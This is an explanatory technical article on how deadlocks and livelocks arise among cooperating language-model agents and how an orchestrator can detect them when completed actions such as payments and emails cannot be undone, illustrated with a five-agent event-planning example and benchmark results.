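# Breaking deadlocks among AI agents without undoing completed actions

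## How AI agents come to wait for one another

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, now usually a large language model, to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. These steps can include calls to outside services such as a mail server or a booking site. When several agents divide a task, one may have to wait for another's output. Sometimes these waits form a loop, in which one agent waits for a second that is waiting, directly or through other agents, for the first. Computer scientists call this standstill a deadlock.

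Databases have dealt with deadlocks for decades, usually by cancelling one of the stuck transactions, undoing its changes and letting the rest continue. This works because the changes are in storage that the database controls. An agent that has emailed a hundred guests or paid an airline has changed things outside any such storage, so the software that runs the agent can't undo those actions by restoring an earlier state. Breaking a deadlock among such agents therefore requires leaving the finished actions in place and changing something else.

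### Agents, tool calls and workflows

Unlike a chatbot that answers one question, an agent works in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop as planning, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome and starting over. They use "planning" to mean output that one would call a plan if a person had written it. The word doesn't imply understanding or intent, and neither do "refuses" and "waits" when applied to an agent.

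An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "send this message to this address", that the model writes and the surrounding software executes. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on running several agents at once, treats tool calls as the only channel between an agent and the world outside its context. The context is the running text of instructions, results and earlier output that the model works from. A call can read, as when the agent looks up a fare, or write, as when it buys the ticket. The result of a read stays in the context unchanged, so if the fare rises a minute later, the agent keeps using the old fare until it looks again or receives a message about the change.

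A workflow is a set of steps that agents share, in which some steps need the outputs of others. Each such need is a dependency: printing name badges depends on having the names. (Engineers also use "workflow" more narrowly, as Reid and colleagues do, for model calls that run without an agent's loop.)

The orchestrator is the software that assigns steps to agents, passes outputs between them and records which agents are waiting and for what. In Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the orchestrator is itself an agent, a team lead that plans the work, delegates it and merges the results. Ordinary code can also fill this role. The guide describes another arrangement in which agents coordinate without a lead through shared state, which is a database, file system or document that all of them can read and change. Having no lead removes the single point whose failure would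 halt everything, but it may leave no agent or program with a full record of which agents are waiting and for what.

A committed action is one whose effect has left the workflow's control, so the workflow cannot restore the earlier state by itself. It can undo some other writes, as when an agent deletes a draft it saved. Lyu and colleagues give sent mail and completed payments as examples of operations with no reverse "at any cost". Reid and colleagues write that once an action has crossed from one organisation to another, the organisation that acted cannot reverse it alone, and any recourse takes as long as people or the law take.

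### Why one task goes to several agents

Splitting work this way is expensive. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* reports that several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, and the usual basis for billing) as one agent on an equivalent task. It recommends the split in only three situations. The first is when a subtask produces material, such as pages of order history, that would clutter the context and degrade the model's answers. The second is when parts of the task can run in parallel. The third is when one agent would have so many tools, often 20 or more, that it would pick the wrong ones, while specialists with short tool lists would not.

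Where these conditions hold, the gain can be large. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and research is close to the ideal case because the helpers can search independently. The same article describes tasks with many dependencies between agents as a poor fit for the technology of the time. Even in the research system, the lead agent waited for each batch of helpers to finish, so one slow search could block everything.

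Practice has changed since June 2025. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) writes that a lot has changed in the ten months since his essay advising most people not to build multi-agent systems. Lyu and colleagues list coding products that routinely run agents in parallel, and one system, Kimi Agent Swarm, that coordinates up to a hundred agents on a job.

Outside programming, few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents in mid-2026, according to Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They had not yet seen any organisation link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. A workflow in which a travel agent, a budget agent and a venue agent depend on one another is therefore a little ahead of ordinary practice, though all its components exist.

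### Where the reports on risk put failures of coordination

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals. Conflict is the failure of agents with different goals to cooperate. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, such as between sellers in a market. Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to cooperate, and includes a circular wait among agents that work for one employer.

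Reid and colleagues also describe miscoordination, one of their two families of failure in interactions between agents that a single organisation governs. The other is the spread of errors and leaks from agent to agent. They cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one failure in three came from miscoordination. This miscoordination consisted of reasoning that did not match the action, drift away from the task, failure to ask for clarification and failure to pass on information. The last two can leave another agent without an input it needs, but none of the four is a loop of waits, so the figure is not a rate of deadlock.

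The broader surveys treat the subject less directly. Reid and colleagues cite *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) as finding that failures of agents are distinctively risky because people have fewer chances to step in, and that interactions between agents add further risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts multi-agent risks in a separate category that includes cascading failures and a lack of shared information. One of the experts objected that they are "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists managing multi-agent risks as a matter still under research.

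*DPBench* (2026) tests for deadlock among language-model agents that claim shared resources at the same moment. It finds that success depends on whether the agents can exchange messages before they commit, on the coordination strategy in their prompts, and on the size of the group. Much of the inactivity it recorded came from agents that chose to wait by default, without the circular wait of a textbook deadlock.

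Lyu and colleagues show why designers make agents wait. In one of their runs, an agent was repairing services that had received a faulty software version, while a second agent was preparing a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the version number before the repair and copied the faulty version. Both agents reported success. Across ten tasks on which agents were likely to collide in this way, agents without any coordination passed only 13% of trials. The classical protection is a lock, which reserves a file or record for one agent while the others wait. With locks, the same tasks produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, partly because an agent may hold a lock for minutes while its model generates output, whereas a database would hold it for milliseconds. The tasks were designed to make agents collide, so the figure does not apply to everyday use, but it does show that deadlock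 is a routine result of making agents wait when they work on the same things.

### Five agents and one event

Suppose a company plans a one-day event and gives the work to five agents under one orchestrator. Agent F books flights, agent I handles invitations, agent D closes the deal with the venue, agent B keeps the budget and agent C hires a camera crew.

Two of them have already acted on the outside world. Agent F has bought two non-refundable tickets for named speakers, for a total of $1,800. Agent I has sent 120 emails asking people to save the date.

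Agent D has found a room, but it has been told not to sign the venue contract until agent I supplies a headcount, because the venue charges per person and a room of the wrong size would waste money. The headcount is to come from replies to the formal invitations, which agent I has been told not to send until D supplies the address. D gives out an address only after signing, because the venue could rent the room to someone else before then.

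The other two agents, B and C, are less directly involved. B can close the budget only when it has both D's quote and I's headcount, and D can't give a final quote without the headcount. C needs either B or a human manager to approve the crew's fee, and the manager is available.

| Agent | Task | Completed actions | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Speakers' flights | Bought two non-refundable tickets for named speakers ($1,800) | Nothing |
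| I | Invitations | Sent 120 save-the-date emails | The address, from D |
| D | Venue contract | None | The headcount, from I |
| B | Budget | None | The quote from D and the headcount from I |
| C | Camera crew | None | Approval from B or from the human manager |

The deadlock comes from the combination of D's and I's instructions, so only someone who reads both can see the problem. Each instruction makes sense alone. Whoever wrote D's wanted to avoid paying for empty chairs, and whoever wrote I's wanted to avoid sending 120 people to the wrong building. Nothing has crashed, and no agent has made a reasoning error.

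### Why a restart does not help

Cancelling all five agents and starting again does not undo the actions they have completed. The orchestrator can easily stop the programs, clear their contexts and mark every step as not yet done. But the airline still has the $1,800, the 120 emails have still been delivered, and some of the recipients have presumably moved other appointments. The orchestrator's record is now wrong, because it shows the payment and the emails as not yet done.

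That disagreement can make matters worse. A fresh F, with no record of the first purchase in its context, will probably buy two more tickets, and the company will then have spent $3,600 on four seats, two of which it cannot use. A fresh I sends a second round of save-the-dates. The orchestrator can prevent both by keeping a list of committed actions and giving it to the new agents. That is sensible, but it is no longer a restart from the beginning, and it still doesn't recover the money or recall the emails.

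The new D and the new I are also likely to end up waiting for each other, because they receive the same instructions as the old ones. Agents can take different paths from identical prompts, as Anthropic observed in its research system, but relying on that is a poor plan when each run may buy plane tickets. Even though Anthropic's agents mostly searched, its engineers found restarts too expensive and built the system to resume from the point of failure.

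Cancelling a single agent, as a database would, fails for a different reason. When a database cancels one party, that party releases a lock, which is all the others need to proceed. Agent I needs an address. D seems a good choice to cancel because it has committed nothing, but cancelling it would not produce an address, and whichever agent took over the venue would still need a headcount before signing.

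The tickets and the emails have to stay, so breaking the deadlock means changing the steps that nobody has taken yet. Before anyone intervenes, they need a way to tell that the agents are stuck, because from outside, agent D and agent I look just like two agents waiting for a slow reply. A person or an orchestrator might then give agent I an unconfirmed address or give agent D an estimated headcount. Such remedies have limits, because a contract signed on a bad estimate is one more committed action, and some waits exist because a person wanted the agent to stop there.

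## What a deadlock is, and what only looks like one

Engineers use the word "deadlock" for several different situations. According to *A Theory for Deadlocks*, most papers on the subject either leave the word undefined or define it badly, which accounts for many of their errors. The orchestrator also needs a precise definition to decide whether to intervene. It should leave agent D alone if D is only waiting for a slow reply, but if agents D and I are deadlocked, waiting longer won't help.

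### Coffman's four conditions

The best-known account dates from 1971, when computers had begun to run many jobs at once and had to share disks, tape drives and files among them. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, found that such jobs, which they call tasks, deadlock only when four conditions hold together:

- **Mutual exclusion:** tasks claim exclusive control of the resources they need.
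- **Wait for** (textbooks now write "hold and wait"): a task keeps what it already has while it waits for more.
- **No preemption:** nothing can take a resource away from a task until the task has finished with it.
- **Circular wait:** the tasks form a closed chain, in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

Their illustration is a traffic jam around a square block, with a car stuck at each corner. Two cars can't occupy the same space, each car stays in its space until the next one is clear, nobody is there to lift a car out, and the streets form a loop.

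Removing any one of these conditions is enough to prevent deadlocks. Coffman and colleagues credit Havender with three rules for doing this. A task can request everything it needs at once, give up what it holds when a request fails, or request resources in a fixed order shared by all tasks. The fixed order works because a closed chain of waiting tasks could form only if at least one task requested something out of order.

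The conditions fit agents that lock files against one another, as in the trials by Lyu and colleagues, but they fit agents D and I much less well. An address can go to agent I, agent B and 120 guests at the same time, so mutual exclusion doesn't apply. There is no confirmed address yet, so D holds nothing that agent I could use or that anyone could take away. Only the circular wait remains. Two of Havender's three rules don't help, because neither agent has anything to give up and requesting both outputs at once would not create either one.

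Coffman and colleagues extended "resource" to include data, and even "input information". In their opening example, one task is waiting for a disk, while the task that controls the disk channel is waiting for the first to finish updating a file. The first task needs equipment that the second controls, and the second needs a result that the first hasn't produced yet. So one can describe D as holding an address that doesn't exist yet, but that doesn't help in choosing a remedy.

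*Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) distinguishes resource deadlocks, in which programs wait for things that other programs hold, from communication deadlocks, in which programs wait only for messages from other programs. D and I are in a communication deadlock. This kind is easier to resolve in one respect, because a program waiting for a message can identify the expected sender, while a program waiting for a file may not be able to identify which program has it.

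### Waits for all, for any and for some

A wait graph is a diagram with an arrow from each blocked agent to every agent whose output it is waiting for. For the event, agents D and I have arrows to each other. Agent B has arrows to both D and I, and agent C has arrows to B and to the human manager, who is included because an approval is also an output.

The arrows don't show how many of the outputs an agent needs. B needs both the quote from D and the headcount from I, so it has an all-of wait. C needs approval from either B or the manager, so it has an any-of wait. In a k-of-n wait, an agent needs any k of n outputs. If the company required quotes from two of three printers before anyone ordered name badges, the badge order would have a 2-of-3 wait.

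*Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases* (Knapp, 1987) gives a practical reason for k-of-n waits. Some databases keep copies of a record on several machines, and a program must lock more than half of the copies before changing the record, so that two programs cannot change it at once. With four copies, each program needs three locks, so if two programs hold two each, both are stuck waiting for a third.

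All-of and any-of waits are special cases of k-of-n waits. An agent that needs all of five outputs needs 5 of 5, and an agent that needs any one of them needs 1 of 5. One can also write any k-of-n wait using only "and" and "or", but this quickly becomes unwieldy, since a wait for 10 of 20 outputs would have to list 184,756 groups of ten.

Whether a loop in the wait graph is a deadlock depends on the kind of wait. When every agent needs everything it waits for, a loop is always a deadlock. *SyncPlan* (2026), a system for coordinating language-model agents over long tasks, treats any loop as a deadlock.

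With any-of waits, the same test gives false alarms. Suppose B needed only C's confirmation of the camera crew's fee to close the budget, while C was waiting for either B or the manager. B and C would form a loop, but neither would be stuck, because the manager could approve the fee, C could then confirm it, and B could close the budget. For any-of waits, Knapp instead looks for a knot, which is a group of agents whose arrows, followed as far as they go, always lead back into the group. The loop between B and C isn't a knot because one of C's arrows leads out to the manager.

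A loop test can also miss stuck agents. Knapp points out that a program outside any loop can be deadlocked because it needs something from a program in one. When programs wait on conditions that mix "and" with "or", he knows of no familiar shape in the graph that marks a deadlock.

### One definition for every kind of wait

A short procedure finds the deadlocked agents without searching for particular shapes in the pattern of waits. It starts with a group of all the participants that can proceed now, then repeatedly adds every agent whose condition the group can satisfy, until there are none left to add. The agents still outside the group are deadlocked, because they can never proceed even if everyone in the group delivers all they can.

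In symbols, let $N_i$ be the participants that agent $i$ waits for, and let $k_i$ be the number of their outputs that it needs. Let $R_0$ contain everyone who is not waiting. Each round then produces

$$R_{t+1} = R_t \cup \{\, i : |N_i \cap R_t| \ge k_i \,\}$$

and the procedure stops when $R_{t+1} = R_t$. For an all-of wait, $k_i$ is the size of $N_i$, and for an any-of wait it is 1. For a mixed condition such as "the quote, and approval from either B or the manager", one checks the condition itself instead of a count. An output that is already on its way counts as delivered, since Chandy and colleagues likewise require that no messages be in transit before they call a group deadlocked.

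On the event, the procedure goes as follows.

| Participant | Needs | Joins the group that can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| F | Nothing | At the start |
| Human manager | Nothing | At the start |
| C | Approval from B or from the manager | In round 1, through the manager |
| D | The headcount from I | Never |
| I | The address from D | Never |
| B | The quote from D and the headcount from I | Never |

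Round 2 adds nobody, because no one is waiting for C. Agents D, I and B remain. B is just as stuck as the other two, although it lies outside the loop because neither D nor I needs anything from it. If someone intervened to get D and I moving, B would follow without further help. If they closed the budget by hand instead, D and I would still be waiting for each other.

Small changes in the conditions change the answer. If the manager had left the company and nobody had replaced them, C would have only B to turn to, and the deadlocked set would grow to four. If B needed any two of three figures (D's quote, I's headcount and C's fee), it would get the fee but still need one more. If any one of the three were enough, B would be free in round 2.

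The procedure takes at most one round per participant, and adding agents in a different order doesn't change the result, because an extra delivery never makes a met condition false. Coffman and colleagues use the same reasoning for interchangeable equipment. Their algorithm looks for a task whose request the free units can cover, assumes that it finishes and returns everything it holds, and then looks for the next. If two tape drives are free, a task that holds one and needs two more can finish, which leaves three drives free. When the algorithm can find no more such tasks, the ones that remain are exactly the deadlocked ones.

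Both versions work only if nothing is used up. A tape drive is returned after use, and any number of agents can receive the same address. If two agents each needed the last $500 in the budget, the procedure would count both as able to continue, although only one could have the money.

### Agents that could deliver and don't

The definition assumes that any agent able to deliver does so. Software designers usually assume this too, sometimes without much comment. Chandy and colleagues assume that every message arrives correctly after a finite delay and, in the main part of their argument, that no program fails.

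*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for writing agent workflows that are deadlock-free by construction. In one example, two models read a patient's notes, judge whether the patient has sepsis, and exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a round limit. The language guarantees that any partly finished run can continue to completion, but not that every call to a model returns an answer, so a workflow proven deadlock-free can still hang.

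**A slow agent.** Suppose D has asked agent F for the speakers' arrival times, and F has been comparing timetables for six hours. F is running, so it belongs to the starting group and D is not deadlocked, however long F takes. Chandy and colleagues describe a program that will send its message only after finishing a loop. They note that deciding whether the loop ever ends amounts to the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve for all programs. They therefore treat a program that is waiting for a running one as not deadlocked. A time limit can establish that F is late, and an orchestrator may reasonably act on that, but it doesn't establish that D is deadlocked.

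**A crashed agent.** If F stops running halfway through the timetables, whether this is a deadlock depends on whether anything will restart F. If an orchestrator restarts crashed agents, F can still deliver after a delay, so D is again waiting for a slow agent. If nothing will restart F, neither F nor D can ever proceed, and the procedure leaves both in the deadlocked set even though there is no loop between them. Many engineers would call this a failure and use "deadlock" only for programs in working order. Whichever term they use, someone has to restart F, and D's instructions can stay the same.

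**A lost reply.** Suppose that D has signed the contract and sent the address, but the message never reached agent I. D has finished its step and isn't waiting for anything, so the procedure puts D in the starting group and adds agent I in the next round. But agent I will wait forever, because D has no reason to send the address twice. The assumption is false even though the wait graph is correct. A second request from agent I would fix this, since sending an address again does no harm.

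A manager who is on holiday for two weeks can still approve the camera crew's fee after returning. By the definition, C is therefore delayed, not deadlocked, even if the approval comes after the event and is worthless. The definition has no deadlines, so it counts an agent as able to proceed even when it will be too late. A manager who has read the request and is deliberately withholding approval is a different problem, because the manager may intend C to wait.

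Because of cases like these, a deadlock is possible but not certain when every agent is waiting. Teaching notes on deadlock from the University of Virginia give the rule of thumb that a deadlock is likely if all the threads in a program (its separate lines of execution) have stopped to wait for resources. It isn't certain because a time limit may be about to expire, or another program may be about to release what the threads need.

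### Agents that are busy and get nowhere

Some groups of agents look healthy but make no progress. For example, a guest asks whether the company will pay for a hotel. Agent I passes the question to agent B because it concerns money, and B passes it back because it concerns a guest. Each handover is a completed step with a plausible reason, and each uses a model call, but the guest never gets an answer.

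This is a livelock, meaning continued activity that makes no progress. In an example from the Virginia notes, programs detect a deadlock, back off, try again and reach the same deadlock. When the same few states recur in the same order, as with the guest's question, the livelock is also an oscillation. Language models can produce a less regular kind, in which two agents keep rewriting each other's draft of the programme. A check for exact repetition would miss this kind because no version exactly matches an earlier one.

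The procedure for finding the deadlocked set does not help with a livelock, because I and B are both running and belong to the starting group. A deadlock is visible in a single snapshot of who needs what from whom, but recognising a livelock requires watching for some time and measuring progress, for example by counting the guests' questions answered. Even then, a long, useless exchange can be hard to tell from a long negotiation that is about to succeed.

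An error in the record of dependencies can also cause a livelock. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of difficult tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The task is to build a version of the game *Doom* that runs on a supplied simulation of a machine with a MIPS processor. The settings of the compiler, the program that turns source code into an executable file, have to match the simulated machine's memory layout, but the system left out that dependency when it divided the work.

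One agent then built the game without knowing the memory layout. Another ran it, saw it fail and asked for a rebuild. The first agent changed compiler settings unrelated to the fault, the second ran the game again, and so on. Yuan and colleagues call this a "local deadlock", meaning cyclic dependencies that prevent overall progress.

This isn't a deadlock by the definition used here. In the recorded dependencies, the testing agent waits for the building agent, which waits for nobody, so both can proceed. Adding the missing dependency doesn't produce a deadlock either, because the memory layout was in the simulated machine's code, and an agent that knew it needed the layout could have looked it up before the first build. Yuan and colleagues expect that with the dependency in place, the work would have ended after a few rounds of building and testing. The two agents were in a livelock. Neither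 was waiting for the memory layout they lacked, so an orchestrator that watched only the wait graph would have detected no problem.

The opposite error, recording a dependency that doesn't exist, does bring agents to a standstill. Yuan and colleagues note that an agent may then wait for information that never comes. If the venue charged a flat fee and every room held 200 people, D wouldn't need a headcount, but it would keep waiting for one because its instructions required it. Deleting the requirement would fix this.

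Yuan and colleagues also examined low-scoring runs on four sets of tasks. They found "local deadlock" more often in systems with several agents, especially in programming work, where later steps depend heavily on earlier ones. Their category includes agents that are still actively rebuilding a game, so the finding covers failures to make progress in general and doesn't measure how often others end up like agents D and I.

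### Language models as dining philosophers

The most direct test of deadlock among language models uses a puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, each holds one fork and waits for the neighbour on the right to put down the other. All four of Coffman's conditions hold as long as nobody gives up a fork before eating.

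In *DPBench*, each philosopher is a separate instance of the same language model. On each turn it learns who holds the two forks beside it, how hungry it is and how many meals it has had. It then chooses to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release whatever it holds or wait. A philosopher that has both forks automatically eats and puts them down. A run lasts at most 30 turns. In one mode all the philosophers choose at once, and in the other they act one after another, so each sees the result of the previous move.

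The test covered five models from 2025 and a baseline that chose moves at random. With five philosophers, no messages and the standard prompt, they deadlocked in the following shares of runs.

| Model | Runs in each mode | Acting at once | Acting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 0% |
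| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% | 0% |

Random moves did better than every model when all players acted at once, though the gap to GPT-5.2 is within the margin of error. Five copies of one model, with the same instructions and the same view of the table, tend to make the same choice, which causes the deadlock. Random players rarely all reach for the same side. The standard prompt named the dining philosophers problem and told the models to avoid deadlock, so ignorance of the puzzle doesn't explain the result.

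The researchers then tried to lower the deadlock rate, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most room to improve. One round of messages before each move made almost no difference, with a rate of 87% compared with 90% without messages. With three rounds, none of 20 runs deadlocked, and with five rounds, one did. In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at the same time and can't revise them after reading the others' plans. Extra rounds let them revise, but require four to five times as many model calls. The agents followed their announced plans about three-quarters of the time.

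A paragraph of instructions worked as well as the three rounds of messages, without requiring any extra messages. It told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left fork first, a rule related to Havender's fixed order. Again, none of 20 runs deadlocked, but with so few runs, that result is still compatible with a true deadlock rate as high as 16%.

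Enlarging the table from five philosophers to ten cut the deadlock rate from 90% to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77% to 17% for Llama 4 Maverick. The rate fell because a round table locks only when every philosopher is holding the fork on the same side, which is less likely with ten than with five. Adding a sixth agent to the event team would not help D and I, who would still need the same two outputs from each other.

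Two numbers in the table don't fit this account. When philosophers act in turn, each can see what the last one did, and even random moves never deadlocked. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of these runs and Grok 4.1 in 25%. This is partly because of how *DPBench* counts deadlocks. *DPBench* counts a run as a deadlock if, at the end of any turn, every fork is held and no philosopher has two, or if the 30 turns run out before every philosopher has eaten the required number of meals.

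Claude's runs mostly failed by running out of turns. In its deadlocked runs, about 36% of its moves were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same mode. Almost all the other moves in the runs that timed out were failed grabs. No philosopher ever held two forks, and none put one down. Grok showed a milder form of the same pattern. The researchers call these "timeout deadlocks", distinguish them from a true circular wait, and attribute them to the two models' tendency to wait by default. They explain only the runs in which philosophers acted in turn, so we don't know how many of the deadlocks in the other column were of the same kind.

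Whether such a run is a deadlock depends on what the agents are permitted to do. The rules of the game allowed every philosopher to put down a fork on any turn. Under those rules alone, every philosopher can deliver a fork, so the deadlocked set is empty even when the whole table is holding left forks. If philosophers must also keep a fork until they have eaten, a full table of left forks is a deadlock, but a philosopher who waits beside a free fork is still only idle. Agent D's instructions are stricter than the rules of the game, because it may not sign without a headcount. The definition therefore applies to agents together with their instructions, and changing the instructions can empty the deadlocked set.

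The label also affects which remedy to choose. *DPBench* suggests that a prompt discouraging the wait move would probably have reduced Claude's rate, although the researchers didn't test one. The same prompt wouldn't help D, which has no permitted move until the headcount arrives or someone changes its instructions.

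## Detecting a deadlock while agents are running

Detecting a deadlock requires a record of which agents are waiting for which others. An orchestrator that passes every output between the agents can keep this record. When agent D asks for the headcount, the orchestrator logs that D is waiting for agent I, and it deletes the entry when the headcount reaches D. The log is a wait graph, which a short program can search for deadlocks almost instantly.

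### Searching the orchestrator's log

*SyncPlan* does this in two video games. In *Overcooked*, two cooks make soup in a shared kitchen, and in *Honor of Kings*, up to five heroes hunt an opponent. A single call to a language model produces a list of actions for each agent, and ordinary code carries out the lists. A list can have an agent wait until another agent starts or finishes a particular step, or until something in the game reaches a given state. While one agent waits, the others carry on.

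Before the code logs that agent $i$ is waiting for agent $j$, it checks whether $j$ is already waiting for $i$, directly or through other agents. Writing $j \to k$ for "$j$ is waiting for $k$", the check is

$$R(j,i) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } i = j \\ \text{true} & \text{if } j \to k \text{ and } R(k,i) \text{ for some } k \\ \text{false} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the check returns true, the new wait would close a loop, so the code requests a new plan from the language model. If it returns false, the code adds the arrow and removes it when the wait ends. A loop can appear only when an agent starts to wait, so checking each new arrow finds the same loops as searching the whole graph at every frame of the game. With $K$ agents, the check takes on the order of $K^2$ steps at worst, and on the order of $K$ steps if each agent waits for only one other.

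Suppose that at the event company, agent D starts waiting first. Agent I isn't waiting for anyone yet, so the orchestrator adds the arrow from D to I. Then agent I asks D for the address. The arrow from D leads to I, so this wait closes a loop and the orchestrator raises an alarm. When agent B later asks for the quote and the headcount, the check finds nothing, because neither D nor I is waiting for B. But B is also stuck, and to find it the orchestrator has to follow the arrows backwards from the loop.

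When every wait is all-of, searching for loops is enough to detect deadlocks, because every loop is a deadlock and every deadlock contains a loop. A stuck agent must be waiting for at least one other stuck agent, which must be waiting for another, and so on. Since the number of agents is finite, this path eventually returns to an agent it has already passed, unless it ends at a crashed agent that nobody will restart.

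Any-of waits, in which an agent needs only one of several things to happen, also can't deadlock without a loop, but a loop doesn't always mean there is a deadlock. For example, B and C may be waiting for each other while the manager can still approve the camera crew's fee. The lists in *SyncPlan* can join two waits with "and" or "or", but the check treats both the same way, so an "or" can trigger an unnecessary new plan.

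An orchestrator can avoid this by running the full procedure for finding the deadlocked set whenever it finds a loop. That procedure accounts for how many outputs each agent needs, and the orchestrator doesn't have to run it at other times. Unless a participant crashes or leaves, the wait that completes a deadlock always closes a loop, because the agent that has just stopped must be waiting for a participant that was relying on it.

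False alarms can lower success rates. *SyncPlan* normally requests a new plan only when it detects a problem, and its researchers compared this with requesting one on a fixed schedule. In an *Overcooked* kitchen with scripted mishaps, such as a cook dropping an onion, the fixed schedule cut the fully trained system's success rate from 94.1% to 23.5%. The researchers attribute this to unnecessary plans disrupting actions already under way. In *Honor of Kings*, the drop was smaller, from 86.3% to between 73% and 77%.

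It is unclear how much the loop check contributes, because the researchers never tested the system without it. They did remove stages of the model's training and, separately, a detector for plans that events in the game have made out of date. They report that deadlocks, which carried the largest penalty of any failure, became rarer during training. This suggests the model learned to write plans with fewer loops, leaving fewer for the check to find. The other evidence is a single episode in which the plan sends both cooks across the same floor tile and they wait for each other. The check finds the loop, and the new plan tells one cook to wait until the other has passed.

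The check also covers only waits between agents. If agent F is waiting for an airline that has gone out of business, the check will not detect the problem, because F is not in a loop.

### Sending probes from agent to agent

If the agents belong to several companies, there may be no orchestrator with a complete log. Each agent's software then records only which agents its own agent is waiting for. Chandy and colleagues solved this problem with short messages they called probes. With language-model agents, the surrounding software would have to handle the probes, because a blocked agent's model isn't running.

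A probe for all-of waits carries the names of the agent that started the search, the sender and the recipient. The search begins when a blocked agent sends a probe to every agent it is waiting for. A recipient discards the probe if it isn't blocked or has already sent the output the sender is waiting for. Otherwise, it forwards the probe to every agent it is waiting for, but only once per search. If a probe returns to the agent that started the search, that agent is in a loop.

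The table follows two searches among D, I and B.

| Search started by | Probe (starter, sender, recipient) | What the recipient's software does |
|---|---|---|
| D | (D, D, I) | Agent I is blocked, so it forwards the probe to D |
| D | (D, I, D) | The probe is back at its starter, so D is deadlocked |
| B | (B, B, D) | D is blocked, so it forwards the probe to I |
| B | (B, B, I) | Agent I is blocked, so it forwards the probe to D |
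| B | (B, D, I) | Agent I has already forwarded a probe for B, so it discards this one |
| B | (B, I, D) | D has already forwarded a probe for B, so it discards this one |

D finds the deadlock with two probes. B is stuck too, but its search uses four probes and none comes back, because no agent in the loop is waiting for B. No probe would come back if D were still working either, so B can't tell from its own search whether it is deadlocked and has to learn this from agent D or agent I. The method uses few messages, because a search never sends more than one probe along each arrow.

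With any-of waits, a probe can return to its starter even though another agent could still free the starter. Chandy and colleagues therefore gave a second method, in which a blocked agent starts a search by sending a query to every agent it is waiting for. A blocked agent that receives its first query in a search passes it on to every agent it is waiting for, and replies only when all of them have replied. It immediately answers any further query in the same search. An agent that isn't blocked never replies. The starter is deadlocked if it receives replies from every agent it queried.

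Agent C would query B and the manager. The manager is available and so never sends the reply that means "blocked", and C correctly raises no alarm. Agents D and I are each waiting for a single output, so either method finds their deadlock. But the query method can miss a deadlocked agent that needs several outputs. If B also needed a cost total from F, and F were still working on it, F would never reply and B's search would never finish. B would still be deadlocked, because it could not close the budget without agents D and I.

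### When the record is out of date

Suppose agent I does have a headcount. It sends the number to D and, a second later, asks D for the address. The orchestrator logs I's request while the headcount is still on its way, so its record shows a loop, with D and I waiting for each other. But D can sign as soon as the headcount arrives, so there is no deadlock. Engineers call this a false or phantom deadlock.

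A false deadlock can do lasting damage when agents act on the outside world. If an orchestrator wrongly flags D as stuck, it might give D an estimated headcount, and D might sign a contract for 80 people just before the actual count of 110 arrives.

One protection is a consistent snapshot, which records what every agent is doing and the messages in transit between them. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a method for this in 1985. One agent records its state and then sends a marker to every agent it can message, before sending anything else. Every other agent does the same when it first receives a marker. If an agent has recorded its state and then receives an ordinary message from a sender whose marker hasn't arrived yet, it records that message as in transit.

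The method requires messages between any two agents to arrive in the order they were sent. Agent I's headcount then reaches D before I's marker, so the snapshot shows the headcount as either delivered or in transit and no longer shows the false loop. A real deadlock doesn't resolve itself, so any deadlock in the snapshot will still be there when the orchestrator looks, unless someone has intervened.

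The other protection is to process reports in causal order, so that the orchestrator never acts on a report before it has seen the events that led up to it. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives an example of how ordering events by time can mislead. A testing agent tells a second agent that new code has passed its tests, then discovers a failure. The second agent merges the code before news of the failure reaches it. A log sorted by the time of sending would show the failure before the merge, although the merging agent could not have known about it.

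Bollig attaches a vector clock to each message, which lists how many of each agent's events could have influenced the message. Bollig uses these counts to decide which branch of a workflow an agent should take, but an orchestrator could use them to avoid false deadlocks. If agent I reports every output it sends as well as every wait, the orchestrator would see from the counts on I's request for the address that it had missed an earlier event. It would hold the request until it learned that the headcount had been sent, and then delete D's wait before adding I's.

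Even a correct record can go out of date while a language model is reading it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes an agent that books the wrong travel date because the user changes it in the seconds the agent takes to draft the booking. An orchestrator that is a language model could miss the headcount's arrival in the same way while composing an intervention, so the code that carries out the intervention should check the log again before acting. In Khan's tests, a scheme that checked for conflicting changes added about 8% to the tokens used on one workload, whereas locks multiplied token use by 1.6 to 2.3.

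### Timeouts and spending limits

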